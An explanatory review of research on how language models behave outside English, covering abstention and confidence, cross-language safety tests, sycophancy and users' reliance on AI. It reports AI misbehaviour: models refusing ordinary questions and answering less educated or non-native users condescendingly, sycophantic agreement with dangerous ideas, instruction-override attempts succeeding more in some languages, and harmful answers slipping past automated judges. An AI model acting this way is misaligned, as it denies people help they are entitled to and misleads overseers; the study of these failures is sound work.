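In their own method, the model proposes an answer, comments on it in several related languages, and then uses the comments to decide whether to keep the answer. On one exam in seven South Asian languages, GPT-4 with this method kept a correct answer or withheld a wrong one 67.8% of the time, compared with about 62% for the best earlier method. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) improved on this approach by selecting the most useful comments.

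A model may also contain better information about its limits than its answers show. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) found internal signals of whether a model could answer a question, and these carried over between languages. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) looked for similar signals with mathematics problems, many of them unsolvable. On the unsolvable problems in Greek, one Gemma model's written reply matched its internal signal only 29% of the time, but 79% of the time when the prompt mentioned that a problem might be unsolvable.

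That is an easy improvement, but encouraging a model to decline can make it decline too often. A Llama model adapted to Greek rejected more of the impossible problems in Greek than in English, but it also rejected more of the solvable ones.

### Declining or giving imperfect help

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that a model should decline to answer when it can't handle a language reliably, and then suggest a better-supported language or refer the user to a person. A model that does this will also withhold some good answers.

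*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy and confidence in 25 models that choose among fixed options, for example to sort customer requests. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points but confidence by only 1.8. Software that accepted only answers above a set confidence threshold was therefore less reliable in Tamil, where 90% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 95% in English. Raising the threshold restored 95% accuracy in Tamil, but the software then accepted fewer answers. The table applies the averages to 1,000 requests in Tamil.

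| Threshold | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set in English | 800 | 720 | 80 | 200 |
| Reset for Tamil | 600 | 570 | 30 | 400 |

The higher threshold prevents 50 wrong answers but also withholds 150 right ones. For a user with no other source of help, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be true of advice on tuberculosis tablets, but it probably isn't true of help with a cover letter.

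Refusing to answer can be harmful in an emergency, so Gabriel and colleagues counted some refusals in the Hausa experiment as harmful. Their two scorers had disagreed about garbled or evasive replies to questions about emergencies, including one about a child with malaria who was unable to drink. The first scorer judged 38% of the small models' Hausa answers harmful, and the rate was 25% after the researchers settled the disputed cases.

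If a model refused a language altogether, users would also lose help that it can give. Bansal and colleagues tested translation of pandemic information in languages that aid organizations consider a priority. About half of these languages had a usable system for translating into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one for translating from English. An aid worker could therefore use a model to understand a message even if the model can't write a good reply. For Lingala, Microsoft's translation service scored far higher than any of the language models, so an assistant could direct the user to that service.

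It therefore makes more sense to decline particular tasks than whole languages. An assistant that is weak in Hausa could still summarize a Hausa message in English, but it should not write its own dosing advice in Hausa. For emergencies, a developer could have Hausa-speaking clinicians write a few fixed messages, such as an instruction to take the child to a hospital immediately. The assistant would then only need to identify the topic of the user's message to choose one. Du and colleagues found that models identified a text's topic almost as well in other languages as in English, although they did not test Hausa.

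## Tests of safety behavior across languages

Safety training is meant to stop a model from helping with a crime or encouraging a user to do something dangerous. Early studies found that refusals learned in English weakened in low-resource languages. Newer tests still show weaker protection in many languages, but the gap varies widely between models, and some models are less safe in English.

The gap also affects people who are not trying to break rules. Someone may ask in Farsi how to deal with a neighbor who makes illegal guns, or describe a risky plan in Khmer and hope the assistant approves.

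### A joint test in ten languages

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Vij, Chua and colleagues report that government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions, and some were harmless.

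Human reviewers judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. On average, they accepted 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's. The institutes do not reveal which model is which. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. The table also shows what reviewers found in each language and how often they disagreed with an automated judge.

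| Language | Disagreement with the judge | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | In one set of prompts, 62% of answers came back in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | One model answered more than 75% of prompts in English |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Models sometimes answered a risky question in one language and refused it in the other |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 21 of 496 answers were unacceptable although the English version was acceptable |
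| French | 8.3% | Overall results were within about 1 percentage point of English |
| Korean | 6.7% | Attempts to override instructions succeeded only in Korean 98 times and only in English 29 times |
| Swahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in one category |
| Malay | 5% or less | Answers sometimes drifted into Indonesian or English |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Unacceptable answers were about as common as in English |

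Privacy was an exception to the general pattern. English scored about 8 percentage points below the highest-scoring language for Model A and about 14 points below for Model B.

These results are rough because the institutes ran the tests only once per language, several languages had only one reviewer, and the tests date from early 2025. But the two models' averages differ by more than 11 percentage points, so a user's protection depended about as much on the model as on the language.

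### Safety outside the declared scope

One of the two models officially supported only English, leaving nine of the ten languages unsupported. Neither model officially supported Cantonese or Telugu, so a bad answer in either language did not contradict the developers' claims about language support.

Both models answered Telugu prompts anyway. The Telugu reviewer found very few cases where a model said it did not understand the language, and thought this would have been the most appropriate reply to most of the prompts. The declared scope therefore did little to limit what a Telugu speaker could get from the models. However, the fairly good results in several unlisted languages show that safety training can carry over to languages outside that scope.

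Vij and colleagues suggest that developers train and test their models with original material in the languages of the countries where they deploy them, especially the languages they officially support. This is sensible, but it requires the least from developers that list only English as a supported language. Someone who builds a Telugu product on such a developer's model should assume that nobody has tested the model's safety in Telugu.

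### Harmful answers that automated judges missed

The Japanese institute published a detailed comparison for 400 answers from each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable answers according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

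The judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers and never rejected an acceptable one. A developer who relied on it would have thought both models safer in Japanese than they were. The true disagreement may be larger, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked.

Across the languages, people and the judge disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often rated these answers acceptable because of the warning. Farsi refusals tend to start with a polite explanation, and the judge missed them unless the refusal itself came first. In French, people and the judge agreed on acceptability 97% of the time and disagreed mainly about what counted as a refusal.

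Reviewers also found some answers hard to judge. Some Telugu answers had nothing to do with the question, and reviewers marked many of them as harmless. A model that answers poorly in a language can therefore be rated safe in it.

### A statistical model of safe answers

A simple count of unsafe answers does not show whether the model, the prompt or the language caused them. To separate these causes, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the students are language models, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is

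σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

- θ, the model's general robustness.
- δ, the change in that model's robustness in a particular language.
- β, the hardness of the prompt in English.
- γ, the difficulty of the language for models in general.
- τ, the prompt-specific gap, which is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language after the other terms have accounted for what they can.
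- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

For English, δ, γ and τ are zero. The table uses invented values to show how the terms combine, with α = 1, θ = 1.5 and β = 0.

| Case | δ | γ | τ | Calculation | Probability of a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 − 0 | 82% |
| Swahili, ordinary prompt | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 − 0.2 | 73% |
| Swahili, prompt with a gap | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 − 1.2 | 50% |

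If every prompt were harder in Swahili, the data alone could not show whether to raise γ or every τ. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts whose difficulty changed little between languages and held τ close to zero for them. For the other prompts, the method keeps τ small unless the data clearly support a larger value. The selection is imperfect, since in a simulation where half of all prompts had a gap, 27% of the selected prompts did too.

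Each of 61 model configurations answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, giving about 1.9 million responses. The configurations come from running 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at up to four randomness settings each.

The share of prompts that became harder than in English was 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were more common for physical harms such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination. Similar shifts occur in tests of ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, depending on the language, 34% to 63% of the questions it checked in a translated mathematics test differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions.

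### Models that were less safe in English

Unexpectedly, 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so the 22 results are not independent. The pattern appeared in six of the 16 models.

Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the Bengali rate was lower because Grok understood Bengali less well and so could give less harmful information. They used another model to detect signs of incomprehension, which appeared in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. Correcting for these responses changed the results by less than 1 percentage point.

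On a second set of prompts, the number of configurations that did worst in English was again 22, this time out of 53, but eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern and eight of OpenAI's now did. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one dataset, but a single test cannot show which models have it. On the original prompts, OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as older studies would predict. Zhang and colleagues do not know why the companies' models differ.

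A lower rate of unsafe responses in Bengali doesn't necessarily mean that Bengali speakers get a better assistant. About 14% of the prompts were mostly or entirely harmless at face value, such as a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. Refusing this question counts as a safe response, but it leaves the user without help.

### Why studies disagree

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found almost no transfer of safety training from English to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion weights. They took the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and safe English prompts and called this the refusal direction. They then measured how much of it appeared when the model read the same kinds of prompts in the other languages.

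In 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, less than 10% of the English signal remained. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, where about 27% remained, but the Swahili signal was slightly negative in the two other models. For literal translations into Hausa, the signal was between −1.6% and 1.0% of the English signal.

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring different things. Zhang and colleagues graded answers, while Oppong and colleagues measured internal signals and did not check whether the models gave harmful answers. A model might refuse a Hausa prompt through some other internal process, even if this signal is weak. A weak signal is a reason to test a model in Hausa, but it can't show how often the model would fail.

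The studies also cover different models and languages. Zhang and colleagues tested only closed commercial models, and their low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which probably get more attention from commercial developers than Twi and Hausa do. Small open models can run offline at a clinic, so the study with the worse results may be more relevant there.

Translation errors also distort some results. Native speakers checked 945 of the translated prompts for Zhang and colleagues and found noticeable problems in 11%. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car had become one about warming it up, and only 43% of the responses counted as safe, which created one of the largest apparent gaps in the data. Such errors explain a few extreme cases, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ.

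A translation error can also make a request sound more innocent. In the institutes' test, "forge" became "copy" in a Malay prompt about handwriting, which changed the model's response.

The evidence supports a persistent safety gap for small open models and for languages with very little training text, but not the assumption that every commercial model is safest in English.

### Agreement with dangerous ideas

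A model can also do harm by agreeing with a user's dangerous idea. The tendency to agree regardless of the facts is called sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion weights for sycophancy in 38 languages and on 33 topics, from entertainment to substance use.

Shah and colleagues wrote two replies to each prompt, one that agreed with the user and one that declined or disagreed, instead of having the models generate their own. For each reply, they calculated the average log-probability the model gave to its tokens, (1/N) × Σ log P(token), where N is the number of tokens. An average of −1.2 for the agreeing reply and −1.5 for the other, for example, counted as a preference for agreeing. The table shows how often the agreeing reply had the higher average.

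| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages with almost no instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The last column includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The increase also appeared on dangerous topics. For Mistral, the gap between the first and last columns was 29.0 percentage points on neutral topics and 28.8 on the most dangerous ones. Several models preferred the agreeing reply in more than 70% of the most dangerous cases in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

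A model built for a narrow set of languages can be less safe in others. Sarvam-M's developers designed it for Indian languages, which make up part of the middle column, and it agreed less often in that column than any other model. In the last column, it did almost as badly as Mistral. A company could reasonably choose it for Hindi or Tamil but would be unwise to use the same product for Khmer.

The method avoids confusing bad grammar with bad judgment, but it may exaggerate the safety problem. A model that has seen few polite refusals in Khmer may give them a low probability because the wording is unfamiliar. Shah and colleagues attribute the problem to tokenizers that split these languages into many pieces. Their evidence can't show whether the cause is the tokenizer or a lack of training data, because Sarvam-M has both a tokenizer and training data suited to Indian languages.

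Written answers can show a milder form of the same problem. When the institutes gave a model a prompt about denying girls an education, its English answer strongly condemned the idea, while its Farsi answer said girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. Under the guidelines, the reviewer had to mark both answers acceptable. On a prompt about a neighbor with illegal guns, the English answer advised avoiding contact and reporting the matter to the authorities, but the Farsi answer suggested talking to the neighbor.

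### Harms that depend on local circumstances

Translated safety tests mostly contain harms first described in English. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes weaknesses in handling a language from weaknesses in handling a culture, where local laws, institutions and customs change what is harmful. For example, a model may write fluent Swahili but miss an insult that Kenyans would recognize.

Local law can also make a test question pointless. One of the institutes' prompts treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation. The Cantonese reviewer, who judged answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

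Local people can find problems that translators would miss. In an exercise organized by Singapore, more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite translated prompts with local expressions and settings. In Hausa and Twi, all three models in the main comparison showed a weaker refusal signal for the local versions than for the literal translations. The differences were small, and in Amharic one model showed the reverse.

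There are still few safety tests for African languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds that benchmarks almost completely neglect culturally specific risks, such as a model giving unsafe advice in Hausa about toxic local products. Recent exceptions include a benchmark for four West African languages and UbuntuGuard, which bases its tests on African policies.

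### Safety training and filters

Developers can improve the model or add a filter, a separate program that checks users' messages and the model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when safety measures fail outside English, it is often unclear whether the model or the filter failed, so developers need to test the model and the finished product separately. Lemofouet and colleagues describe several remedies.

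| Remedy | How it works | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data and filters | Developers train a filter on examples from the region | A Southeast Asian filter blocked attacks 48% more successfully than a mainly English one | Collecting good examples takes time and native speakers |
| Translation before checking | Software translates a message into English, then checks it | It beat multilingual filters in most low-resource languages | Translation can remove local meaning |
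| Preference training | Developers reward safe answers over harmful ones | Toxic output in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, fell by 99% | Few languages have enough human judgments |
| Consistency training | Developers train the model to treat a request alike in all languages | Safety improved without sample answers in each language | The model must already represent the language fairly well |
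| Changes to internals | Researchers edit or replace the weights most involved in safety | Harmful answers fell with little loss of general ability | Researchers have hardly tested it in African languages |

The results come from different tests, so they can't show which remedy is best. For a small company with a Hausa product, translating messages before checking them looks like a practical start because it can use existing tools. The company should still add local examples. Translating data to train a filter can have the opposite effect from translating messages to check them. Developers of a filter for Singapore found that carelessly translated training data made the filter worse.

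The quality of training data can matter more than its quantity. In Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another project, developers trained models to imitate a stronger model's refusals, but some of those refusals were ambiguous. Training on the unfiltered set raised the success rate of misuse attempts by up to 16.6 percentage points.

Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a new language weakened a model's safeguards, even though the training text was harmless. Companies that adapt Llama 4 to languages outside its list, as Meta allows, should therefore repeat the safety tests in the original languages as well as in the new one.

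None of these remedies makes up for a lack of pre-training text. The review concludes that their benefits will remain marginal in African languages as long as the underlying models cover those languages poorly.

### Three tiers of languages

The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing languages into three tiers:

- Full testing capability for a set of priority languages.
- Basic testing capability for additional languages.
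- A minimum level of safety for low-resource languages, together with targeted research.

Developers would choose the priority languages by number of speakers, variety of language families and scripts, available resources and the presence of people likely to cause harm. The Forum also recommends reporting results separately for each language and type of harm, and checking automated judges in each language before relying on them. The Japanese results above strongly support doing so.

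The Forum wrote the proposal for tests of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the criteria would need to change for ordinary use. Hausa has many speakers, which counts toward the top tier, but its lack of resources could put it in the bottom one. A developer concerned with everyday safety should also consider how many people depend on the model because they have no doctor or lawyer to ask. Adding that criterion would move Hausa up.

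The tiers would be more useful to deployers if developers published them. A developer could state in a model card that Hausa has only the minimum level of safety and name the tests that support this.

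## Experiments on users' backgrounds and knowledge of machine learning

Most tests give a model a question without any information about the person asking it. But two people who ask the same question can end up with different results. The model may give one of them a worse answer because of something they said about themselves, or it may give both the same wrong answer and only one may notice. A developer can correct unequal answers by changing the model, but helping people notice mistakes may take training or a better interface.

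### Answers to users with different backgrounds

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tests whether models give some people worse answers than others. The researchers placed a short biography of an invented user before each question and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The researchers compared these answers with the models' answers to the same questions without a biography.

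On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. The effect was smaller on the science questions, and for GPT-4 it was not statistically significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Refusals increased in only one model.

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated non-native speakers |
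|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Claude refused about 3.6% of questions without a biography and nearly 11% for these users. Refusals counted as incorrect, so they explain part of Claude's lower accuracy. The other two models did not refuse more often for these users, so they must have chosen more wrong answers.

When Claude refused less educated users, 44% of its replies contained condescending, patronizing or mocking language, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English, and one described a question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude also refused to discuss certain topics, including nuclear power and women's health, with less educated users from Iran or Russia.

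Nationality usually mattered less than education. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about equally well for highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, but Claude did significantly worse for those from Iran. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that post-training is part of the cause. Raters may prefer answers that match their own mistaken beliefs, and a model may learn to withhold an answer from someone who might misunderstand it. The experiment did not test either explanation.

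These results describe older models, not current ones. A language model wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. All the questions were in English. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but many assistants now store details about their users between conversations, which gives a model similar information. A developer could repeat the test on a current model by sending it the same questions with and without such details.

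A person's dialect can also reveal their background. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not compare dialects, so their results can't show whether someone who writes in Nigerian English gets worse answers than someone who writes in standard American English. To find out, researchers could have speakers write each question in both forms without changing its content. If the answers to one form were worse, the model might be misinterpreting the dialect, or it might be interpreting the question correctly but responding as if the writer knows little. Asking it to restate each question in standard English would help distinguish these causes.

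In health care, a user's apparent profession may also matter. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) describes an event at which faculty, students and staff asked models health questions while posing as patients or medical professionals. The answers differed in accuracy and safety between the two roles. But the participants wrote their own questions, so those posing as medical professionals may also have used more precise terms. The health worker in Nigeria might therefore get a different answer about the tuberculosis tablets by mentioning the clinic, using clinical language or doing both.

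### Willingness to use AI

Seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that, for most uses, people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. In each of four groups asked for predictions, between 64% and 74% expected people who knew more about AI to be more willing to use it. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

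The studies measured AI literacy, meaning factual knowledge about AI, instead of asking people how much they knew. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on where companies use AI, how it works and how to use it well. They then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer went with a rating 0.05 points lower, so ten more correct answers would go with a rating half a point lower.

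The results of the first four studies of individuals, converted to correlations, range from −0.07 (almost no relationship) for general interest in AI products to −0.32 for preferring AI to a person on five tasks. The −0.32 result comes from 1,006 adults chosen to represent the US population.

Tully and colleagues attribute the greater enthusiasm to a sense of magic. People who scored lower on the test felt more awe at AI doing things that seem to require human qualities, such as a sense of humor, yet they rated its abilities lower and feared its effects on humanity more. For tasks that people associate less with human qualities, such as calculations, people with more knowledge were more willing to use AI.

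Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from marketing AI to people who know less about it, and that explaining the technology may reduce its appeal. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that presenting AI as magical may lead customers to overestimate it. A developer that clearly explained where its model performs poorly in Hausa might lose some of the customers who most needed the explanation.

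### Overconfidence and self-rated knowledge

People who are willing to use a model don't necessarily use it well. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people in the United States worked on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, well above the 9.5 averaged by an earlier group of 3,543 people without AI, but below the 13.7 ChatGPT averaged on its own.

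The participants thought they had solved 16.5 of the problems. They were also poor at telling which answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong.

Fernandes and colleagues then had the participants rate their own AI literacy on 31 items. Those who reported more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more, but the correlation was small (0.21) and accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. They did not score noticeably higher or lower than the others.

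Both measures depend on how people judge themselves, so the link between them doesn't establish that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Someone who tends to exaggerate may claim both to understand neural networks and to have solved 18 problems, without either belief causing the other. The study gives good reason to doubt that self-rated knowledge protects people from overconfidence, but it can't show how actual knowledge affects it.

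Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT. A person can know that a model predicts the next token without knowing how to check its solution to a logic problem.

Tests of what people can do may be more useful than questionnaires. According to The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?*, researchers at Monash University developed such a test for generative AI and found that university students overestimated their ability to use it.

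### Who notices a wrong answer

People can usually check a chatbot's answer elsewhere. To study whether they do, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. One question was which investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund for India, though none had. The participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

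The researchers measured "chatbot literacy" by asking people how familiar they were with seven items related to AI and chatbots. When the chatbot was wrong, a one standard deviation increase in this score multiplied the odds of finding the right answer by about 1.5, which would raise a 30% chance to 39%. When the chatbot was right, the score made no significant difference to those odds.

It is less clear how they did it, because the literacy score did not significantly predict whether people checked an answer. Checking seemed to be a habit, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never visited one. Trust in chatbots was a better predictor of checking. People with high trust checked less, and they did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

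Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not improve accuracy, although consulting other AI tools did. The websites may not have helped because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which web sources were confusing or contradictory. Most everyday facts are easier to check. The participants also knew that the extension was recording their visits, which may have encouraged some to check more than usual.

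In a 2024 experiment by Kim and others that Yazan and colleagues describe, people with access to AI checked facts less often and answered medical questions less accurately than people without it. Searching the web helped, but overall accuracy remained lower than in the group without AI. This experiment and the trial at two Nigerian clinics suggest that a model's own score on medical questions does little to predict the decisions people will make with its help.

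Clinicians who know little about machine learning may follow AI recommendations more readily. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a 2021 study in which clinicians rated their familiarity with machine learning. Those who were "not at all familiar" with it were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar". Their greater readiness to follow the AI is a mistake only when its recommendation is bad.

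Wrong answers can be worse than no help. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that the researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. Without AI, people answered 27% of the questions correctly and admitted ignorance 44% of the time. With it, they answered 9% correctly and admitted ignorance 3% of the time. The experiment shows how much damage a bad model can do, but it doesn't measure how often people encounter one.

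Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quiz problems, found that they ignored correct suggestions more often than they followed incorrect ones. Such counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model was right. If it gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a student who rejects 10% of the right answers and accepts half of the wrong ones will reject nine good answers and accept five bad ones, even though the student misses half of the model's errors.

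### Why the findings clash

Experiments on AI literacy can seem to contradict one another because they measure different kinds of knowledge and different outcomes. Some measures do not predict performance. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026) asked 116 French pupils about their attitudes to ChatGPT, including whether they knew its limits, and then gave them six science problems to solve with a chatbot. The table compares this study with three others.

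| Study | People and task | Measure of knowledge | Result for people with higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | 1,006 US adults choosing between AI and a person for five tasks | 25-question test | Less willing to use AI (correlation −0.32) |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 246 people solving 20 logic problems with ChatGPT | Self-ratings of technical understanding | Overestimated their scores by more (correlation 0.21) |
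| Yazan and colleagues | 199 people answering six factual questions with a chatbot | Self-rated familiarity with seven items | More often right when the chatbot was wrong (odds multiplied by 1.5) |
| Clerc and colleagues | 116 pupils solving six science problems with a chatbot | Self-ratings of attitudes and knowledge | No difference in scores (correlation 0.01) |

These results can all be true. A person who understands AI may use it less often and still be better at noticing its mistakes. Someone who knows little about AI may use it only for harmless tasks, so greater willingness to use it isn't a sign of poor judgment. People can also catch more of a chatbot's errors than others do and still overestimate how well they did overall.

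The self-ratings also differ in how specific they are. It is harder to exaggerate familiarity with a particular term than a general understanding of AI. This may be why the ratings collected by Yazan and colleagues predicted something useful and those from the French pupils did not, although the two studies also differed in age group and task.

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who used chatbots more often had higher literacy scores (a correlation of 0.41), but they also trusted chatbots more (0.33). Frequent use may teach people how to phrase a question and which mistakes to expect without teaching them how training text affects the answers. Someone who has had years of good answers in English could easily assume that the same assistant is just as reliable in Hausa.

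None of the measures in the table focuses on that mistake. A better test could show people pairs of good and bad answers in their own language and ask which they would act on. Where the law requires companies to promote AI literacy, such a test would also be better evidence of success than employees' ratings of themselves.

### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

Telling people to be careful, the simplest remedy, can backfire. TRR 318's *Study published*, a news item from a German research center, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which participants classified images with advice from an AI system that became less reliable as the experiments went on. Urging participants to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

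More specific warnings have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which reminders to verify an AI system's information reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice. In another, a short text explaining that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. These warnings may have worked better because they told people what to do or when to expect mistakes, which a general call for skepticism does not, but the experiments also used different systems and tasks.

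A health app could follow the same approach with a notice in Hausa saying that the assistant often gets doses wrong in that language and that users should check them against the national guidelines, instead of a general warning that "AI can make mistakes". The developer would need test results in Hausa to write such a notice truthfully.

A model can also express doubt about a particular answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer that begins with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depends on the wording. This can help only if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. Llama 3's confidence in its Yoruba answers, for example, would be a poor guide to which ones are wrong.

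Showing sources may be more useful than showing the model's explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. However, a source in English is little use to someone who reads only Hausa, and many topics have no good source in Hausa.

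Tone can undermine these safeguards. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a version of the chatbot that presented the same answers warmly, with compliments and emojis. The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high as with the neutral version. Their accuracy was not significantly lower, so the effect on final results is uncertain. A company that offers medical advice could still avoid the risk, at almost no cost, by choosing a neutral tone.

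Lack of motivation explains only part of people's low accuracy in the experiment with the usually wrong model. The Next Web reports that paying people for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people achieved without AI.

### Short training

Training can fail in the same way as a general warning. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text. All the students then decided whether to accept each of ChatGPT's solutions to eight math puzzles. Four of the solutions were wrong.

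The students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few students. But they also rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19%, and that difference was significant. They felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, but overall they were slightly less likely to accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones.

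Whether such skepticism pays depends on how often the model is right. The table applies the students' rates to three imaginary assistants.

| Share of advice that is right | Good decisions after the brief introduction | Good decisions after the longer text |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 62% |
| 50% | 63% | 57% |
| 10% | 48% | 53% |

At these rates, the longer text would help only if fewer than about 29% of the model's answers were right. The estimate is rough because the study was small, and it treats all mistakes as equally serious. But it shows why the same advice can't suit every language. General distrust might protect someone who asks a small offline model for medical advice in Hausa, but it would lead an English speaker with a strong model to reject many good answers.

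Students who spent longer on solutions rejected more of them, whether the solutions were correct or wrong. The extra thought seems to have made students more suspicious in general rather than better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

Longer training with practice has shown more promise. Clerc and colleagues gave 76 of their 116 pupils, who were 13 to 15 years old, a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. These pupils practiced judging prompts and answers on topics unrelated to the later science problems. Two days later, all the pupils received a suggested prompt for each problem. Half of these prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a poor answer.

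| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
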